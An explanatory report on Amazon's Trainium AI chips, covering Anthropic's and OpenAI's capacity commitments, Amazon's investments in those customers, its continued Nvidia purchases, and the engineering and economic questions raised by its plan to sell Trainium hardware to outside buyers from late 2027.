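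By December 2024, Anthropic had adapted its Claude models to Trainium2. It reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, ran 60% faster than its baseline. Around the same time, Amazon and Anthropic announced Project Rainier, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. They said it would provide more than five times the computing power used for the Claude models of the time.

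Amazon reported that Rainier opened in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 chips. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips could carry out the 10^26 operations of a very large training run in about nine days. Erlichman said the cluster was built for training, but Amazon says it also runs finished models. By 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips in all.

Its April 2026 agreement covers up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, five gigawatts would power about 3.3 million chips. Later chips will probably draw more, so the real number may be lower.

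### OpenAI and Apple

OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, or roughly 1.3 million chips on the same assumption. Amazon says this use will begin to build up in 2027. Erlichman wrote in June 2026 that the chips were already "running a piece of OpenAI's infrastructure". He may have meant an early deployment, or written as if the agreement had already taken effect. Either way, OpenAI's commitment is so far better evidence of expected demand than of how well Trainium works.

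OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to program the chip in detail. TechSpot reported that Diamant said they would put a lot of engineering effort into "the last 5% of performance". The effort is worthwhile at this scale because 5% of a $100 billion commitment is $5 billion.

Apple is a much smaller user. Erlichman wrote that Apple uses some of Amazon's chips but runs its consumer AI on chips it designs itself. At AWS's conference in December 2024, Apple executive Benoit Dupin said the company used Graviton and Inferentia for services such as search and was in the early stages of evaluating Trainium2 for training. Apple's name adds little to the case for Trainium, because an evaluation is not a large order.

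### Is Amazon paying its own customers?

Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes their orders less convincing as evidence of demand for Trainium. If Amazon gives a company money and the company spends it on Trainium, Amazon's chip revenue rises without any new money from outside. The customer may also have chosen the chip partly to get the investment.

Erlichman put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at about $8 billion, but that figure was already out of date. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion, bringing the total to $13 billion, and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. In February, it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and the rest if certain conditions are met.

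The 2026 agreements therefore total up to $75 billion, a third of the $225 billion in Trainium commitments. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI spent all of it on Trainium, they would need to find most of the money for those commitments elsewhere. Each company also has its own revenue, which was approaching $30 billion a year according to reports cited in Jassy's letter.

Amazon also gains if the investments do well. Erlichman cited an estimate that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion, roughly three years of chip revenue at the current rate. Anthropic was a private company, and its planned stock market listing would replace that estimate with a market price. Changes in the stake's value can affect Amazon's profits a good deal. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operating income rose by nearly $11 billion, but its net income fell slightly, mainly because the same quarter of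 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

The usual reply is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to use Trainium. Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's and Nvidia's chips. In February 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic expected, in its most optimistic forecasts, to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $80 billion through 2029 to run its models. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's GPUs for years and still uses both.

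This is only a partial answer, because an AI company short of computing power will take almost any chip it can get. Buying Trainium as well as GPUs shows that the chip is useful, but not that the buyer prefers it. Anthropic's custom kernels are better evidence, since it would have little reason to write them if it used Trainium only because an investment required it.

Large orders from companies that Amazon doesn't fund would settle the matter, but the known examples are small. TechSpot reported that Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, got a model running on Trainium within a couple of months with help from Amazon's staff and AI agents, but that it still does most of its work on Nvidia's chips. Decart, a video start-up that Amazon presented as a satisfied customer, is no longer independent evidence because Amazon has made a $7.5 billion deal for most of its technology and team. Google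 appears to have a broader customer base for its own AI chips. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that demand came from nearly 100 customers, EconoTimes reported.

Relying on two customers is also a risk. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Goldman that if Anthropic's models stopped getting more powerful and popular, neither Anthropic nor Amazon would win. OpenAI's commitment has since made Amazon less dependent on Anthropic, but a general fall in demand for AI would hurt both customers.

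### Why Amazon keeps buying from Nvidia

Diamant told Erlichman that Amazon was not trying to replace Nvidia and compared AWS to "the everything store", an old nickname for Amazon's retail business. A shop can sell its own brand beside a famous one and profit from both. AWS earns money when a customer rents an Nvidia GPU, and if it offered only Trainium, it would lose customers whose software needs CUDA.

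Amazon's purchases support Diamant's statement. In October 2025, Jassy told investors that the company was buying "a lot of Nvidia", according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025). In spring 2026, Amazon announced that it would deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs, starting that year. Later that year it announced two million more, along with joint work on processors, networking and robotics. In his conference speech on 1 December, Garman said AWS already had "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" and would add the two million over the next two years, Haranas reported.

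A million Nvidia GPUs a year would roughly equal the number of Trainium chips Amazon received in the year to spring 2026, but the GPUs would cost far more. At SemiAnalysis's estimated prices, a million GB200s cost $53 billion and a million Trainium3 chips cost $22.5 billion. Newer Nvidia chips may cost more than the GB200.

Amazon can buy more from Nvidia every year while Trainium does a growing share of the computing, as long as total demand keeps rising. Trainium already handles most of the inference on AWS's Bedrock service. Diamant also had a practical reason to be polite about Nvidia, since AWS needs a steady supply of GPUs and Nvidia decides which customers get the newest ones first.

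Jassy was more combative in his letter. He wrote that AWS would always have customers who chose Nvidia, but that "a new shift has started", which he compared to Graviton's effect on Intel. Before Graviton, nearly all work on AWS ran on Intel's processors. Now 98% of AWS's thousand largest computing customers use Graviton, though many also still use Intel chips.

The comparison with Intel has limits, because most programs can move to Graviton with modest changes, while custom CUDA code is harder to move. Amazon also came late to AI chips. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip*, published the week of Garman's speech, called AWS a "laggard" in both AI chips and models. For now, Amazon gains most by using Trainium for the work it does cheaply and renting out Nvidia's GPUs for the rest.

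## Will Amazon sell the chips to other companies?

Amazon plans to start selling Trainium to other companies at the end of 2027. 鲍 reported that Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, announced the plan on the earnings call of 29 October 2026, saying that demand was strong and that customers kept encouraging Amazon to offer the chip outside AWS. Xie and colleagues understood the announcement to refer to Trainium3, which will be two years old when sales start.

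### How the plan emerged

Jassy first raised the idea in his April shareholder letter, published on Amazon's news site, which also described a hypothetical $50 billion chip business. He wrote that demand for the chips was so high that it was "quite possible we'll sell racks of them to third parties". Bloomberg Law reported on 9 April that the company was considering sales.

By June, Amazon was talking to possible buyers. DeSantis, who runs Annapurna, confirmed the talks in a Paris interview for Bloomberg Law's *Amazon in Talks to Sell Chips in Bid to Undercut Nvidia* (2026), published on 18 June, but declined to name the companies. Amazon's shares rose by as much as 1.8% on the news, adding roughly $47 billion to the company's value at the day's high, based on about 11 billion shares.

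Six days later, Erlichman wrote that Amazon rents out its chips but doesn't sell them. Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, told him, "We're looking into it," but had nothing to announce yet. The interview probably took place at least a week before the article, because the footage was held for a week. That would put the visit on or before 17 June, the day before Bloomberg's report, though Erlichman could still have added the news before publication.

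In late September, Amazon was still presenting the cloud as an advantage of its chips, because customers could benefit "by simply launching an instance". Jassy announced the outside sales five weeks later. In 鲍's report, the announcement stated an intention but gave no buyer, price or quantity.

### Complete machines

Amazon seems to be planning to sell complete machines. Jassy mentions racks in his letter, and Diamant told Erlichman that Amazon could "deliver servers to our customers". Few buyers would have much use for a chip on its own, since much of an UltraServer's speed comes from the boards, switches and links that Annapurna designed around the chip.

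AWS already has an arrangement partway to selling chips, called AI Factories. The customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the machines, which can contain Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs or both. On 1 December, AWS and Anthropic announced that companies could use Claude in their own buildings this way, according to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026). These projects should give Annapurna some experience of unfamiliar buildings, but after a sale the buyer's staff would have to run the machines instead of AWS's.

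### What selling adds to the engineers' work

AWS chooses the power supply and cooling in its data centres, so engineers in Austin can design servers for known conditions. A buyer's data centre may be warmer, have a less steady power supply, or lack enough power. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.5 kilowatts, the air-cooled UltraServer needs about 48 kilowatts in each of its two racks, and the liquid-cooled one needs about 108 per rack. Many older data centres can supply and cool only about ten kilowatts per rack.

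Heat and unsteady voltage also expose marginal chips, which work in some conditions and fail in others. Annapurna would have to test its chips under the worst conditions it allows in any buyer's building. Some chips that would run well for years at AWS would fail that test or need a slower clock.

Networking may be harder still. The links inside an UltraServer come with the machine, but data also has to travel between UltraServers and to storage. At AWS, Annapurna's Nitro cards handle that traffic. A buyer may already have another company's switches and its own software for assigning jobs to machines. Annapurna could sell Nitro cards with the servers and make them work without the rest of AWS, or it could adapt the servers to other network cards.

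Either way, the engineers would have more combinations to test. If buyers used four makes of switch, three kinds of network card and three releases of Neuron (Amazon's software for the chips), there would be 36 combinations, and a fault might appear in only one of them. AWS can avoid much of this by standardising its equipment and deciding when to update it. Outside operators would update when it suited them, so Annapurna would have to keep supporting old releases.

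Selling the chips would also change how they are repaired. Annapurna can monitor the chips in AWS's data centres, but a bank or a government agency might not let monitoring data leave its building. The customer's technicians would then need tools and manuals good enough to find a fault without help from the chip's designers. Annapurna would also lose evidence about rare faults, which show up only when engineers compare very large numbers of chips.

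Even a buyer with only ten UltraServers would need those tools often. Each UltraServer has 144 chips, so if each chip fails once in five years on average, the buyer would have a failure about every 30 hours. It would need spare parts on site, and perhaps a spare UltraServer. A spare adds 10% to the hardware bill for ten UltraServers but doubles the bill for a company that needs only one. AWS can share its spares among thousands of machines.

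Amazon would also need salespeople who can negotiate warranties, delivery dates and how long it will keep updating the software. Companies that rent the chips can leave most of these questions to AWS.

Some of Annapurna's recent work should make Trainium easier to sell to other companies. The 64-chip UltraServer needs no liquid cooling, and TorchNeuron, the software that runs PyTorch on Trainium, is now open source, so a buyer's engineers can inspect and fix it. Trainium4 should be able to use the same type of rack as Nvidia's GPUs, which would suit companies that have already prepared their buildings for those racks.

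### Customers and profit

DeSantis told Bloomberg that Amazon was "constantly looking at ways to get to more customers". Renting out chips can't reach companies that have already built data centres and want to fill them, or those that have to keep their data on their own premises. Rival cloud companies might also buy Trainium, although they would then use Amazon's chips to compete with AWS.

Amazon could sell Trainium3 at a markup and still undercut Nvidia. In SemiAnalysis's test with coding agents, Trainium3 did about as much work per chip as Nvidia's GB300 and cost an estimated $1.26 less per hour to own. Over five years of continuous use, that saves about $55,000 per chip. If Amazon added $20,000 to the chip's estimated price, a buyer would still pay about a third less than for the same work on a GB300.

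That calculation applies to one kind of inference and to a GPU that will be old by the end of 2027. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system appears to be much cheaper per token than Trainium3, so a buyer who could get Vera Rubin would probably have no financial reason to choose Trainium3 for that work, even if Amazon sold the chip at cost. Nvidia could also cut its prices in response. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of its margin is right, Nvidia could halve them and still charge twice what its products cost to make.

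Amazon therefore has a better chance with Trainium4, which it plans to launch in the second half of 2027. But AWS's largest customers will want that chip first, so outside buyers may initially get mainly Trainium3. That chip would appeal to companies that can't get enough of Nvidia's newest systems or that want a low purchase price.

Xie and colleagues think Amazon also has a strong case for selling Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Graviton might be easier to sell because it runs ordinary software for Arm processors and its buyers don't have to give up CUDA. The plan Jassy announced, as 鲍 reported it, covers only Trainium.

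### Limited supply and AWS's own rentals

Amazon can sell only the chips that TSMC makes for it, and DeSantis has called getting enough of them the main challenge. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, linked the decision to sell with TSMC's capacity. TSMC may have promised Amazon more chips than AWS can use, in which case Amazon could sell the surplus. Outside sales could also help Amazon get more capacity, since larger customers have more influence over whose orders TSMC fills.

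Much of the future supply is already committed to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their commitments of up to seven gigawatts would take roughly 4.7 million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. Amazon received a little over a million Trainium chips in the year to spring 2026. At that pace, the commitments would use more than four years of production, though some chips already in service may count towards Anthropic's total, and Amazon will presumably increase its orders. Manufacturing and packaging take about four months, so any chips for delivery in December 2027 have to enter production by around August.

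While chips are scarce, each one Amazon sells leaves AWS with one fewer to rent out. Suppose AWS rents out a chip for $12,000 a year and spends $3,000 of that on housing and power. Over five years, it keeps $45,000. If Amazon sold the chip for $40,000, it would receive $5,000 less, but it would get the money at once and avoid the risk that newer chips make this one hard to rent. If customers lost interest after three years, AWS would keep only $27,000.

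Customers who rent chips usually pay AWS for storage, databases and networking too. Amazon would lose some of that business if they bought the machines instead, so AWS has a reason to resist outside sales. Xie and colleagues trace the plan to the December 2025 reorganisation, which took Annapurna out of AWS. That is plausible, since DeSantis no longer has to protect the rental business, but Jassy oversees both sides and can settle any dispute between them.

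### Buyers' attachment to Nvidia

When Trainium3 came out, Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 90% of the market for chips used to train large language models (Taipei Times, 2025). Most buyers therefore have programs that depend on CUDA and engineers who know it. *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026) reports that 85% of AI researchers and developers write in PyTorch. TorchNeuron could therefore help most of them try Trainium, though they would still need to port custom CUDA code.

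Buying Trainium hardware is riskier than renting it. A company can rent Trainium for a few hours, find that its model runs badly and go back to GPUs. A company that has bought a rack has to keep it or resell it, and far fewer companies could use a second-hand Trainium rack than a second-hand GPU. Lenders have accepted Nvidia's chips as security for loans partly because many other companies would want them. Amazon could reduce the risk by letting buyers test their software on rented chips first, which Nvidia can offer only through cloud companies.

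### Google's example

Google is the nearest precedent. It designed its AI accelerator, the TPU, for its own services and then rented it out through its cloud for years. In November 2025, news reports said that Meta would use Google's chips in data centres. The Taipei Times wrote that this had "caused tremors" in the industry.

At the time, Google had just released a leading AI model that it had trained on its own chips instead of Nvidia's, which was a persuasive advertisement for those chips. Amazon's best advertisement for Trainium is Anthropic, which doesn't rely on Trainium alone.

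Meta's interest shows that a cloud company can find a large customer for its chips even in a market Nvidia dominates. It is weaker evidence that ordinary buyers would want them, because Meta builds its own data centres, originally developed PyTorch and has enough specialist engineers to adapt its software to an unfamiliar chip. A company with a few dozen racks and a small technical team would need much more help from the supplier.

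Amazon is also starting later. If it delivers its first machines at the end of 2027, that will be about two years after the reports about Meta. By then, the companies best able to use a chip other than Nvidia's may have signed contracts with Google.

### Is Amazon selling because demand is weak?

After the June report, some observers suspected that Amazon had chips to spare. *Amazon In Talks To Sell Its Trainium AI Chips To Other Firms* (2026), a blog post that apparently came from the financial site ZeroHedge, suggested that the company lacked either the demand or the capacity to use all its chips itself. Those are different problems, and a sale would make sense in both cases. It would cost Amazon something only if chips were the scarce item:

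| What AWS is short of | Effect of selling a chip |
|---|---|
| Customers | Amazon earns money from a chip that would have stood idle |
| Buildings or electricity | Amazon earns money from a chip that it had nowhere to run |
| Chips | Amazon gives up a chip that AWS could have rented out |

The evidence suggests that Trainium has enough customers. In April, about two months before the talks became public, Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, according to MarketBeat's summary of that quarter's call. Customers have since reserved most of the capacity that AWS plans to add in 2027 and 2028. In October, Jassy said customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as AWS installed it, D'Innocenzio reported.

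All of these statements come from Amazon, which wants investors to believe that its spending will pay off. AWS's 39% sales growth is firmer evidence, and Amazon has forecast more than 40% for both 2027 and 2028. But those sales include Nvidia GPU rentals, so they are better evidence of demand for computing power in general than of demand for Trainium.

A shortage of buildings or electricity is a more plausible reason to sell, because an outside buyer would bring its own building and grid connection. AWS installs about 2.25 million AI chips a year. At 1.5 kilowatts each, those would need about 3.4 gigawatts of additional power annually, more than three large nuclear reactors generate. DeSantis's remark about TSMC suggests that chip supply is currently a tighter limit than buildings or power, though that could change before the end of 2027.

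The suspicion of weak demand may apply more to the future. Much of the current demand comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. If either cut back, Amazon could have chips on order from TSMC with no cloud customer to use them, and it could sell them to other companies instead. The first deliveries should be better evidence of demand than the announcement. If Amazon sells Trainium3 while AWS's own customers are still waiting for it, demand is strong, but the sceptics will have a better case if it sells mainly machines that those customers have passed over for Trainium4.
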